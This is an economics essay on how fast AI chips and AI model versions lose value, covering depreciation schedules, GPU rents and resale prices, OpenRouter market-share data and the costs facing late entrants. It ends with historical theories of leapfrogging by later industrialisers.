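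Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran its Titan supercomputer, which had 18,688 graphics chips, for nearly seven years. But the chip assemblies needed three rounds of repairs, including one on the circuit boards. A *d* of 5% a year seems a fair guess for a well-kept cluster, and would leave about three quarters of its capacity after six years.

### How long firms depreciate them

Accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip with a four-year life, which adds $10,000 a year to a company's expenses. Assuming an eight-year life instead would halve the yearly expense and raise reported profits, though nothing about the chip or the business would have changed.

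The big buyers lengthened these lives in the early 2020s. By 2025, their filings gave the following figures for servers.

| Company | Useful life | Last change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Up from 5 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Up from 5 in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers, 6 for others | Down from 6 for the first group in January 2025 |

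Amazon had moved to six years only in 2024. It explained the partial reversal by the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, accused the big technology firms of overstating the useful lives of their chips, which have a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that the firms would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

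Depreciating chips over a longer life delays the expense without reducing the total. If a firm spent the same amount on chips every year, its yearly depreciation would eventually equal that amount whatever life it chose. Burry's gap is large because spending is growing so fast. A firm whose spending doubles every two years would report depreciation equal to 62% of its current spending with a three-year life, but only 42% with a six-year life.

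Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered the critics at a conference in November 2026, saying that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal, an accounting professor, thinks this argument is less conclusive than it seems. A company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still have made a bad investment, and a chip that still runs may earn too little to justify its book value.

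He reconstructed Meta's chip fleet from public data to find out how much an outsider can check. He chose Meta because it rents no computing power to outsiders and has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have. He concluded that investors need information that would let them test the accounting and the returns separately. Market prices are only a cross-check for a company like Meta, because it keeps its chips and uses many of them for jobs that have no outside market, such as ranking advertisements.

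A chip's accounting life matters little to a firm choosing between buying and waiting, because the chip brings in the same cash from customers whichever depreciation schedule the firm uses.

### What chips rent for

Rents fell steeply for two years and then recovered. Renting an H100 cost roughly $7 to $10 an hour at launch in 2023, according to Hashrate Index. IntuitionLabs, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the short-term rent at $6.62 in late 2023 and $2.83 in February 2026, an average fall of nearly a third a year. At the late 2023 rate, an H100 rented out 80% of the time would have brought in about $46,000 in a year, more than its retail price. The first owners could therefore absorb the later fall in rents if they rented their chips out quickly.

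Longer contracts were cheaper. SemiAnalysis surveyed cloud companies and their customers to build an index of one-year H100 contract rates for *The Great GPU Shortage*. The rate fell to a low of about $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Burry made his accusation about a month after the low. At $1.70, a $40,000 H100 rented out 85% of the time would have brought in $38,000 over three years, less than its purchase price even before electricity costs.

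Carmen Li, who heads the data company Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand rents for A100s, H100s and B200s had all fallen in 2025 and then risen by 15% to 20% since January 2026. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026) reports that B200 rents rose from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. The article, which the site labels as AI-generated, calls this a rise of 50% to 80%, but the prices it gives imply 10% to 20%.

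Rents rose most sharply after that. By late November, B200 rents were 48% above their late-August level, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. The market rate for an H200 was $6.53 an hour, about what an H100 had cost three years earlier.

By then rents were already falling from their peaks. On an index of actual rental deals, B300 rents had dropped 24% since mid-October, while H200 rents had dropped 16% and B200 rents 9% since early November. SpaceX cut its price to small customers for Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. At full use, the chips would bring in roughly $670 million a year less at that price than at the market rate.

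The B300, the newest of the three chips on the index, fell the most. This looks more like the effect of extra supply than of obsolescence, which should hurt older chips most. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that part of it comes from AI companies that committed to more capacity than they could use.

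### What used chips sell for

In September 2026, about a year after the B200's launch, reports put its resale price at 158% of the original, the most surprising figure in the dispute. MPAK (2026), in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже*, a report on a Russian technology site, traces the number to a post on X by Silicon Data. In the same data, the H100 had lost less than half of its price in four years, and the A100 had fallen to 25% of its original price.

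Silicon Data has a commercial interest in this market. Li also runs Compute Exchange, which sells refurbished chips and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), opened a resale market in July. The figures may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for figures from other sources.

Other prices vary widely. In *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, Laurent (2026) found new 40-gigabyte A100s listed at $10,000 to $12,000 and refurbished ones at around $7,800, while a Reddit commenter had seen used cards go for $2,000 to $4,000. He warns that such asking prices do not establish a market-wide discount. In *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, James (2026) reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers in China had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after the crackdown cut off supply.

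*The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), published by the hardware dealer Standard Mobile Company, describes large technology companies retiring clusters barely two years old and A100s trading at $2,800 to $4,500, down from $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023.

These numbers conflict less than they appear to, because they are measured from different dates. An A100 worth 25% of its launch price after six years has lost about a fifth of its value each year. Someone who bought one new in 2023, when the design was already three years old, lost about 70% in three years, or a third a year. A six-year depreciation schedule would still have valued that buyer's chip at half of what it cost, so Burry's criticism fits this case well. It does not fit the H100, which was selling for more than 50% of its cost after four years, when the same schedule would have valued it at 33%.

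The autumn fall in rents came after Silicon Data published the B200 figure. If used prices followed rents, they should still have been above their September level in late November, because rents were 9% below their peak but far higher than in August. But a buyer pays for future rents, and SpaceX's offer of H200s at $5 for 2027 suggests that owners expect rents to fall. Hashrate Index also reports an earlier drop in used prices. Used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, above the retail price of $25,000 to $40,000, and then their price fell sharply as supply increased.

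### Why better chips have not made old ones cheap

Epoch AI's estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year implies that a given amount of computing power gets 26% cheaper annually. For running language models, the gap between generations can be wider. The investment blog behind Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future* gives a B200's output as about 12,300 tokens a second, against 3,000 for an H100. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.)

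If B200s were in unlimited supply, nobody doing this kind of work would pay more than a quarter of the B200's rental price for an H100. In early 2026, H100s rented for more than half the B200's price. The comparison favors the B200, because the B200 uses a compact number format that the H100 lacks and some jobs cannot use. Still, much of the difference probably comes from shortage, because a customer who cannot get a B200 must choose between an H100 and no chip at all.

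Supply grew quickly, but demand evidently grew faster for most of 2026. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July was $89 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to IntuitionLabs.

Memory chips were another bottleneck. They now account for 30% to 40% of the cost of building an AI accelerator, up from less than 20% two generations ago. Temple 8 argued that rising memory prices limit how far the value of existing chips can fall, because a B200 bought for $40,000 in late 2025 would cost more to replace a year later.

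Replacement cost puts a weaker floor under used chip prices than it seems to. Rajgopal points out that the relevant replacement cost is the price of the same useful work, which a newer chip may do more cheaply even if the old model has become more expensive to make. Replacement cost also supports a used price only while somebody wants the capacity.

Old chips can also move to less demanding work. SiliconANGLE describes a "value cascade" in which a chip spends two years training models, two years answering users in real time, and two more on batch jobs that can wait. This schedule is a plausible plan rather than a measurement, but the rents that six-year-old A100s earn are hard to explain without something like it.

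Open models, whose weights are free to download, add to this demand because anyone with a suitable chip can run them. According to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn argues that this keeps older Nvidia chips economically useful.

Nadella's argument about software has some support too. SemiAnalysis compared the output of B300s running the same model with and without three software techniques: spreading the model's parts across many chips, reading prompts and writing responses on separate chips, and predicting several tokens at once. Output was lowest with none of them and highest with all three.

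Whether such disembodied progress raises the value of existing chips depends on demand, and the evidence on demand is less favourable. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that as token prices plunged, usage surged but spending growth slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist who studies business purchases at the payments company Ramp, told him that the heaviest users of AI were slowing their spending the most. If customers eventually respond to cheaper tokens by spending less in total, software gains will start to lower the value of chips.

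Chip rents cannot keep rising for ever while token prices fall. Anthropic's token prices fell 49% between late August and late November, while B200 rents rose 48%. A developer renting at market rates would have had to produce 2.9 times as many tokens per chip to keep rent at the same share of revenue. Better software is unlikely to have raised output that much in three months. Some of the price cut may reflect models that need less computation per token, and the rest must have come out of developers' margins.

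They may have been able to afford it. SemiAnalysis estimated that margins on running models had risen from under 40% to over 70% within a few months, even as token prices fell. Phillips considers sustained profits unlikely any time soon. Both could be right, since the margin on running models excludes the cost of training them.

### One purchase, worked through

In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion and used $40 billion as its yearly revenue. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared this with data-centre companies' disclosures. Huang's revenue figure, equal to $40 million a year per megawatt, matches what CoreWeave earns on contracts of three to six months.

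Suppose a firm builds one megawatt of capacity for $50 million, finds short-term customers immediately, and pays an assumed $5 million a year to run it. Its cost of capital is 7% a year. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that rate for nearly all of CoreWeave's existing debt. Each year, wear reduces capacity by 5%, and the price of new equipment with the same performance falls by 26%.

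After a year, the firm has $35 million in rent, net of running costs, and equipment worth $35.2 million. The total is $70.2 million, a return of 40%. A firm that waited has $53.5 million, including interest. At the new price, the early investor could own 1.9 megawatts of capacity, compared with 1.44 for the firm that waited. The next table varies the assumptions.

| What happens during the year | Rent after running costs | Equipment value | Total | Compared with waiting |
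|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents hold, new equipment gets 26% cheaper | $35.0m | $35.2m | $70.2m | +$16.7m |
| Rents hold, new equipment gets no cheaper | $35.0m | $47.5m | $82.5m | +$29.0m |
| Rents average 30% less, new equipment gets 26% cheaper | $23.0m | $35.2m | $58.2m | +$4.7m |
| Rents average 30% less, equipment loses half its value | $23.0m | $25.0m | $48.0m | −$5.5m |
| Rents hold, but the site opens six months late | $17.5m | $35.2m | $52.7m | −$0.8m |

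In the first case, buying is better than waiting even though the equipment loses 30% of its value, because the rent is high. The user cost plus running costs comes to $23.3 million a year, so rents would have to average 42% less than Huang's figure before waiting became the better choice. SpaceX's autumn price cuts of 20% to 35% would not make waiting better by themselves, but they would if resale values also collapsed.

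A six-month delay hurts the owner about as much as a 42% fall in rents. Every month that chips sit in a warehouse or wait for a power connection costs their owner about $3 million in lost income, while the release of newer chips gets closer. A firm without a site and electricity ready may do better to order later.

The calculation also changes if the owner wants safe income. Cape Fear Advisors found five-year contracts at only $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year per megawatt. At the top of that range, the contract and the used equipment left when it ends would be worth about $62 million today, more than Huang's $50 million cost. At $13.45 million, the average for the data-centre company Nscale, they would be worth only $41 million, and the owner should not build unless it can do so for less than that.

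Long contracts also give a rough idea of how fast the market expects rents to fall. A customer paying $18.7 million a year for five years would pay the same overall as one whose rent started at $40 million and fell by about a third each year. Epoch AI's hardware trend and ordinary wear would together produce a similar decline. Owners accept less for a guaranteed customer, and some signed when rents were lower, so the market probably expects a slower fall. Even so, people who sign long contracts do not seem to expect the high rents of 2026 to last.

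Higher borrowing costs would reduce the early investor's advantage but not remove it. Rike and Buchanan report that buyers of CoreWeave's newer bonds want returns of 15% to 16%. At 15%, the break-even revenue in the example rises from $23.3 million to $27.3 million, and a 32% fall in rents would be enough to make waiting better.

A glut is the most likely reason AI chips would lose value quickly. If JPMorgan is right, manufacturers will ship 43% more AI chips in 2027 than in 2026, and each new chip will do more work than the last. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which may send more capacity to the United States. A glut would affect an owner whose customers can leave on 90 days' notice, as SpaceX's can, within a few months. It would affect a firm that had kept its cash and waited just as soon.

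## How fast AI models lose value and what their developers keep

AI models lose their market much faster than the chips that run them do. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, sold under one name. It cannot wear out, because a version from 2024 answers a question today exactly as it did at release. Its *d* is therefore zero, and any value it loses is due to obsolescence. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that a leading version loses 96% of its market share in a year. The knowledge its developer gained by making it seems to last much longer.

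### Measuring the loss

The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers buy access to models from nearly every major developer. Buyers can switch models by changing one piece of text in their code. Zhang and colleagues used archived copies of OpenRouter's pages to find how many tokens each model version handled every week, and multiplied those counts by list prices to get its revenue. Their data cover 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

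They focused mainly on 62 frontier versions, which ranked in the top tenth for capability when they launched. They measured each version's decline from four weeks after launch, to give buyers time to adopt it. From that point, the median frontier version lost half of its share of revenue within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks, and 96% within a year.

Zhang and colleagues measure a version's market share rather than its revenue because growth in the market raises the revenue of old and new versions alike. A version with 10% of a market worth $100 million a year earns $10 million. If the market is worth $1.2 billion a year later and the version's share has fallen to 0.8%, it still earns $9.6 million, even though more than 99% of buyers' spending now goes to something else.

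This is roughly what happened on OpenRouter. Its revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, and the versions still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. But if OpenRouter's revenue had grown only as fast as the leading developers' total revenue, a version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. Market growth is also no reason to prefer an early version to a later one, because a firm that waits can sell its new version in the same larger market.

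Zhang and colleagues state their rates in log points. An asset that loses *x* log points a year keeps exp(−*x*) of its value, so a loss of 3.2 log points leaves 4%. The next table converts their two main estimates, and the rates accountants use for similar assets, into percentages.

| Asset | Log points a year | Loss in a year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2 | 96% | 11 weeks |
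| Carried-over capability | 0.5 to 0.7 | 39% to 50% | 12 to 17 months |
| Custom software in the US national accounts | 0.40 | 33% | 21 months |
| Servers with a six-year accounting life | 0.28 | 24% | 30 months |

Estimates of how fast a model version loses value range from 2.4 to 3.6 log points a year, depending on the method. That is a loss of 91% to 97% a year, so the uncertainty makes little difference in percentage terms.

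Developers keep selling versions long after most buyers have left. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral publish retirement dates, and their median version stays available for 16 months. They announce a version's retirement after a median of 11 months, when it has 2.5% of its peak share and has already earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. An accountant who spread the version's cost over 16 months would recognise its loss of value much too slowly.

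### Who takes the lost share

Old versions lose revenue because buyers leave for newer ones, not because of price cuts. Individual versions hardly get cheaper, since their list prices change in only 3.5% of the weeks they are on sale and some of those changes are increases. But newer versions offer more capability for the money, so the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year.

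It is hard to tell which newer version causes an older one to lose share. A leading version faces a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks, so there are almost no periods without a release to use for comparison. Zhang and colleagues instead used versions that were at least 26 weeks old and whose prices had not changed. They assumed that these versions lose share only because the alternatives improve, and counted which versions gained share.

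Newer versions from other developers took 84% of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 14%. If buyers tend to stay with one developer, its successors may account for about a third, with rivals still at 79%. (These add up to more than 100% because the old version itself gains some appeal in that calculation.)

The 84% depends on the choice of yardstick. It falls to 53% when the yardstick versions are at least 52 weeks old, though few versions that old existed early in the period. It is safe to conclude that rivals account for most of the total, but less certain that they account for four fifths.

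A developer cares much more about whether it loses share to competitors than about which competitor gains it. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, a period when several rivals also released models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost most of its value, but Anthropic kept some of the customers.

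### How rivals' progress sets the rate

A version that stands still falls behind at the speed of the frontier. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a formula for the rate at which a version's share shrinks:

rate of decline = *θ*(1 − *s*)*g*.

Here *s* is the version's own share, *g* is the yearly growth of capability at the frontier, and *θ* measures how strongly buyers respond to capability. Capability is measured in standard deviations, which reflect how much the models on sale differ from one another.

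They estimate *θ* at 2.74, so a lead of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share by about 15. The frontier advances by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a frontier version's average share is 1.6%. The formula therefore gives a loss of 2.78 log points a year, close to the 2.56 they measured from the gains of other versions.

Buyers care about capability more in some uses than in others. A frontier version loses half its share in nine weeks in programming, which makes up half of the classified traffic, and in 29 weeks in role-play. Across twelve uses, the measured declines average 96% of what the formula predicts, but the fit for a single use can be poor. For translation, the formula predicts a rapid decline, but the data show none.

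The formula also implies that if a developer with 27% of the market released nothing new, its share would fall by 2.07 log points, or 87%, in a year. If every company selling proprietary models stopped improving them while open-weight models kept advancing at the frontier's current pace, each company would still lose about 41% of its share a year to open-weight models.

### Earning the money back

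With interest at 10% and a loss in value of 3.2 log points a year, a version worth $100 million has a user cost of $330 million a year, so it must start out earning that much after running costs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a version must earn its value within about four months.

The version earns at that pace only at launch, because its earnings fall with its market share. In a market that did not grow, it would earn about two thirds of its value in the first four months and nearly all the rest by the end of the year. In a growing market, it has longer to earn. OpenAI's revenue has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about 4.5-fold. At growth rates in that range and a 60% margin, a version that cost $100 million to train needs revenue at a yearly rate of $260 million to $310 million one month after launch to recover that cost.

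Many AI model versions seem to earn back the cost of their final training run. Among ten versions with rough estimates of that cost, the median earned 2.6 times as much after deducting the cost of running the model. The returns ranged from 0.1 to 28 times, so at least one version lost about 90% of what its final training run cost.

But the final run is a small part of what developers spend. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on computing for research as on the final runs of the versions they released that year. The median version could not have repaid its share of that research. The spending makes sense only if the research also improves later versions.

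These rates come from buyers who can switch easily. Companies that have tested and approved a version for their own systems probably switch more slowly, and OpenRouter's data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts. They also leave out developers' own consumer products, such as chat apps, where the old version may lose users even faster because the developer changes the default. A developer with many long contracts could have much more time to recover its costs than these rates suggest.

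### What the developer carries over

Carried-over capability is the data, methods and infrastructure that a developer takes from one model version to the next. Nobody sells it separately, so Zhang and colleagues infer its value from how long a developer's lead lasts. They found 47 releases that substantially improved a developer's position relative to the five leading developers. The gain averaged 0.51 standard deviations in the month of release, 0.33 six months later and 0.20 after a year.

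Their fitted rate of decline is 0.74 log points a year, or 0.47 if they count only the larger jumps, hence the range of 0.5 to 0.7. This rate is much less certain than the rate for versions. Its 90% interval runs from 0.17 to 1.42, which is a decline of 16% to 76% a year. Even 1.42 is well below the lowest estimate for versions, so the difference between the two assets is probably real. The revenue gained from such a release showed no measurable decline within the year, though that estimate is also imprecise.

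The developers in this comparison kept releasing new versions. A developer that gains customers with one release has more money for the next, which may partly explain why its lead lasts. The capability a company carries over from earlier releases therefore keeps its value only if the company keeps turning it into products. By the formula's figures, a company that stopped would soon have few customers, even with excellent methods.

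Even so, leads close faster than in the RAND simulations, where a follower closed technology gaps at no more than 0.30 log points a year. Companies may catch up faster than whole economies do.

Anthropic may have been able to reuse much of its pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, across three versions of Claude Sonnet. Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards good results. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The later versions gained from better reinforcement learning.

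Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, even though each of its early model versions lost nearly all its share.

How much a developer has left after a year depends on how it divides its spending between versions and carried-over capability, and no developer discloses this split. If all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research computing in 2025 went into versions, only a fifth to a quarter of it added to their capital, and the rest replaced what had become obsolete. If a tenth went into versions and the rest into carried-over capability, about half added to their capital. The low cost of final training runs makes the second case look more plausible, but some of the research must have served only one version.

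### Whether the race involves too little investment

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest too little from society's point of view, even though they replace models so often. Part of a developer's reward for improving its model is profit taken from rivals, which makes society no richer, so this pushes developers to invest too much. But customers also benefit from the improvement by more than they pay for it, and developers ignore that extra benefit, which pushes them to invest too little. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the first effect is 74% as large as the second.

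The direction of this result comes more from the assumptions than from the data. In the demand model, a better version takes customers from every alternative in proportion to that alternative's share. Some of these customers come from free or open-weight models, and they benefit without reducing any proprietary rival's profit. If each developer also sets its launch price to maximise its own profit, the second effect must be larger whenever anyone uses those alternatives, and the data determine only how much larger.

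Zhang and colleagues find a result in the same direction when they drop the pricing assumption and use observed profit margins, with ratios between 15% and 89%. Their main comparison holds rivals' investment plans fixed, but they also simulated a race between two developers that respond to each other. More frequent releases would again have been better for society.

The measure of society's interest consists of developers' profits, customers' benefits and the cost of computing. It leaves out accidents, misuse and any other harm from faster progress, and counting these could reverse the conclusion. The result also gives a single company no reason to invest sooner, because the extra benefit would go to its customers.

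### What a later entrant saves

A company that enters a year late avoids paying for versions that are already obsolete and can train its first model with better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 sets of tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in a year and less than $3 million in two years.

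Anthropic's recent disclosures also suggest that better methods matter more than larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the very largest models may be among the exceptions.

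A newcomer could afford a final training run of 10²⁶ calculations. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rents for $2.35 an hour, the contract rate of March 2026, the run costs about $160 million. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That total presumably includes the cost of serving customers, but it still suggests that the final run is a minor obstacle.

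A newcomer also needs the methods for using 10²⁶ calculations efficiently, and only some of those methods are public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the combined factor is 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year.

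This is far less than six, but the two numbers measure different things. Patel and Han tested only pretraining, so their figure excludes gains from reinforcement learning. They also used very small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. A newcomer with a large budget would therefore get more than a 1.9-fold gain from public methods, while one with a small budget might never get the sixfold gain.

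The next table shows what it would cost to repeat a $100 million training run under each assumption.

| What the newcomer benefits from | Gain a year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pretraining methods and data | 1.9-fold | $53m | $28m |
| All algorithmic progress | 6-fold | $17m | $2.8m |
| All algorithmic progress and cheaper hardware | 8.1-fold | $12m | $1.5m |

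The last row adds Epoch AI's 1.35-fold yearly improvement in hardware, but a newcomer who rented chips in 2026 would not have got that saving because rents rose. The table leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs.

Leading developers work hard to keep their methods private. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The amount of computation used in training is also sensitive. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that publishing it put the company at a competitive disadvantage. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently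 than its peers. If so, a newcomer cannot count on matching its costs.

### Matching last year's leader and overtaking this year's

A newcomer may not need to train a model to match an old one, because it can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. The gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations between early 2024 and May 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. With the frontier advancing by 1.03 standard deviations a year, the lag shrank from about nine months to about four and a half. These figures are based on test results, and an open-weight model may do worse than its scores suggest in work that the tests do not cover.

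Matching an old model is cheap partly because it is worth so little. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of *θ* implies that a version one year behind the frontier would attract only about 6% as much use as a frontier version at the same price. To attract equal use, its seller would need to charge between a quarter and a sixtieth as much, depending on how sensitive buyers are to price, so its revenue would be at most a quarter of the frontier version's. If the weights are free to download, other sellers can also undercut that seller.

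This year's leader benefits from the same public progress as a newcomer trying to overtake it, and also has its own methods. Suppose the leader spent $100 million on its best training run last year and spends $400 million this year. You estimates that Anthropic's total computing costs are growing fourfold a year, though its training runs may be growing more slowly. A newcomer with equally good methods needs only $17 million to match last year's model, but $400 million to match this year's. If its methods are six months out of date, it needs about $980 million to match this year's model.

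The leader gets no such discount from its earlier training runs. It still has to pay for this year's run, and last year's model will soon earn little. Its advantage is the methods, data and customers it already has. A newcomer that can hire people who know the methods, or work them out independently, avoids the $580 million penalty for being six months behind. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that several companies have stayed close. In late 2025, the ten best models, from at least three developers, were within about four months of progress of one another at the frontier's usual pace.

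That pace may be changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models, after pretraining, predict text from the company's own code. Since early 2026, this measure has improved about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Broader measures of capability have not sped up as much, as Radar Digital notes, and researchers disagree about why. If frontier capability started to grow twice as fast, a version would lose half its share in six or seven weeks instead of thirteen, and methods six months out of date would be as much of a handicap as methods a year out of date are now.

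## Whether later entrants have overtaken early investors

AI developers have not competed for long enough to show whether early leads last. Countries and manufacturers have competed for much longer, and some early leaders have been overtaken. Britain industrialised first, but America and Germany later passed it. Few firms that open a new market still lead it decades later. But early investors can lose their lead for many reasons besides having invested early.

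### Britain's penalty for going first

In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), Thorstein Veblen argued that Britain was at a disadvantage because it had industrialized first. Germany could borrow British industrial methods without the customs and conventions that had grown up around them, and start with newer equipment. Veblen's best-known example was the small British railway wagon. Larger wagons carried freight more cheaply, but British engineers had built the terminals and sidings to fit small ones.

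In 1955 the economist Marvin Frankel gave a general account of why equipment becomes harder to replace as an industry ages. A young industry can replace one machine without changing the rest. As it matures, its parts come to depend on each other, and a better component may not fit unless the owner also replaces the parts around it. A newcomer who builds the whole system at once avoids this problem.

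Other economists objected that owning old equipment should never stop a rational firm from replacing it when that would be profitable, because an established firm can scrap what it has and build whatever a newcomer can. Suppose an old plant makes a ton of goods for $60 in running costs, while a new plant would cost $70 a ton, with $40 for running costs and $30 for the plant itself. The established firm does better to keep its old plant, and it makes $10 a ton more than a newcomer would. If the new plant's full cost fell to $55 a ton, the firm should replace the old one. This is Salter's rule for shutting down a machine, and it means that a country can fall behind in productivity while its plant owners do well.

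The objection is correct for a comparison between the old firm and a newcomer that has no plant. But it doesn't show that the firm was right to build the old plant, because somebody who had kept the same money in cash might still be richer.

Divided ownership of connected equipment can also block a worthwhile change. British collieries and coal merchants owned many of the wagons, while the railway companies owned the track. If larger wagons saved a railway $100 but required it to spend $30 on new terminals and the collieries to spend $40 on new wagons, the change would be worth $30 overall. The collieries would still refuse unless the railway compensated them, and it would have to bargain with hundreds of owners. The economist Charles Kindleberger blamed this divided ownership, rather than the age of the equipment, for the survival of the small wagon.

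Using small coal wagons may not have been a mistake. The economic historian Va Nee Van Vleck argued in 1997 that they could take small loads close to the customer, which saved expensive carting by road.

### How experience can hold a leader back

A leading country can fall behind even if it owns no old machines. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, show how this could happen in a model where labour is the only input. The leader is held back because its workers are very good at the old method and earn high wages as a result.

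The model has two countries, Britain and America, with equal workforces. They produce food equally well, but Britain has more experience in manufacturing. A country's productivity in manufacturing rises with the amount it has already made, though by less and less. Firms learn from others in the same country but not from those abroad. Consumers spend a share *μ* of their income, more than half, on manufactures.

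At first Britain makes all the manufactures and America all the food. British wages are then *μ*/(1 − *μ*) times American wages, or 1.5 times if *μ* is 60%. Experience reinforces this pattern because Britain keeps getting better at manufacturing while America learns nothing about it.

Now a new method appears. It is better than the old one for a country with the same experience of both, but nobody has used it yet. If a British worker makes 100 units with the old method and would make only 80 with the new one, British firms have no reason to change. An American firm pays two thirds of the British wage, so even at 80 units per worker its labour cost per unit is 17% below Britain's. In general, the new method attracts the follower if

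*A*₂(0)/*A*₁(*K*) > (1 − *μ*)/*μ*,

where *A*₂(0) is productivity with the new method and no experience, and *A*₁(*K*) is Britain's productivity with the old method after making *K* units. In the example, 0.80 is greater than 0.67.

Britain's wage advantage immediately falls from 50% to 25%. America then learns quickly because its method is new, while Britain has little left to learn about the old one. If British productivity stays near 100, America overtakes Britain when American productivity passes 100. Once it passes 150, America makes all the manufactures and has the 50% wage advantage that Britain used to have.

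In this account, each British firm is right not to switch first, because it would pay for the early, unproductive years and its neighbours would share the lessons. Britain as a whole might still gain from switching, and Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could pay firms to do it.

America would not overtake Britain in any of four cases. If British wages were only 10% higher, neither country's firms would adopt a new method that starts at 80. If the new method were better from the first day even for experienced British workers, Britain would adopt it too. If experience with the old method were useful with the new one, Britain would start ahead in both. And if the new method never became much better than the old, America would catch up only partly.

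The paper's historical evidence is suggestive at best. Dutch income per person was about 50% above Britain's in 1700, but by 1820 Britain was 14% ahead. Brezis and colleagues attribute this to the Dutch keeping to shipping, banking and trade while the poorer English took up cotton spinning. They also thought Japan might be overtaking the United States. Japan's income per person had risen from 18% of the American level in 1950 to 73% in 1979, but it never passed America's. Brezis and Krugman later applied the same model to the rise and decline of cities.

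Any list of countries that once led the world will contain reversals, because only one country can lead at a time. A fair test would also count the followers that never overtook anyone. Overtaking is rare even though low wages are common, so at least one of the other conditions for overtaking must usually be unmet.

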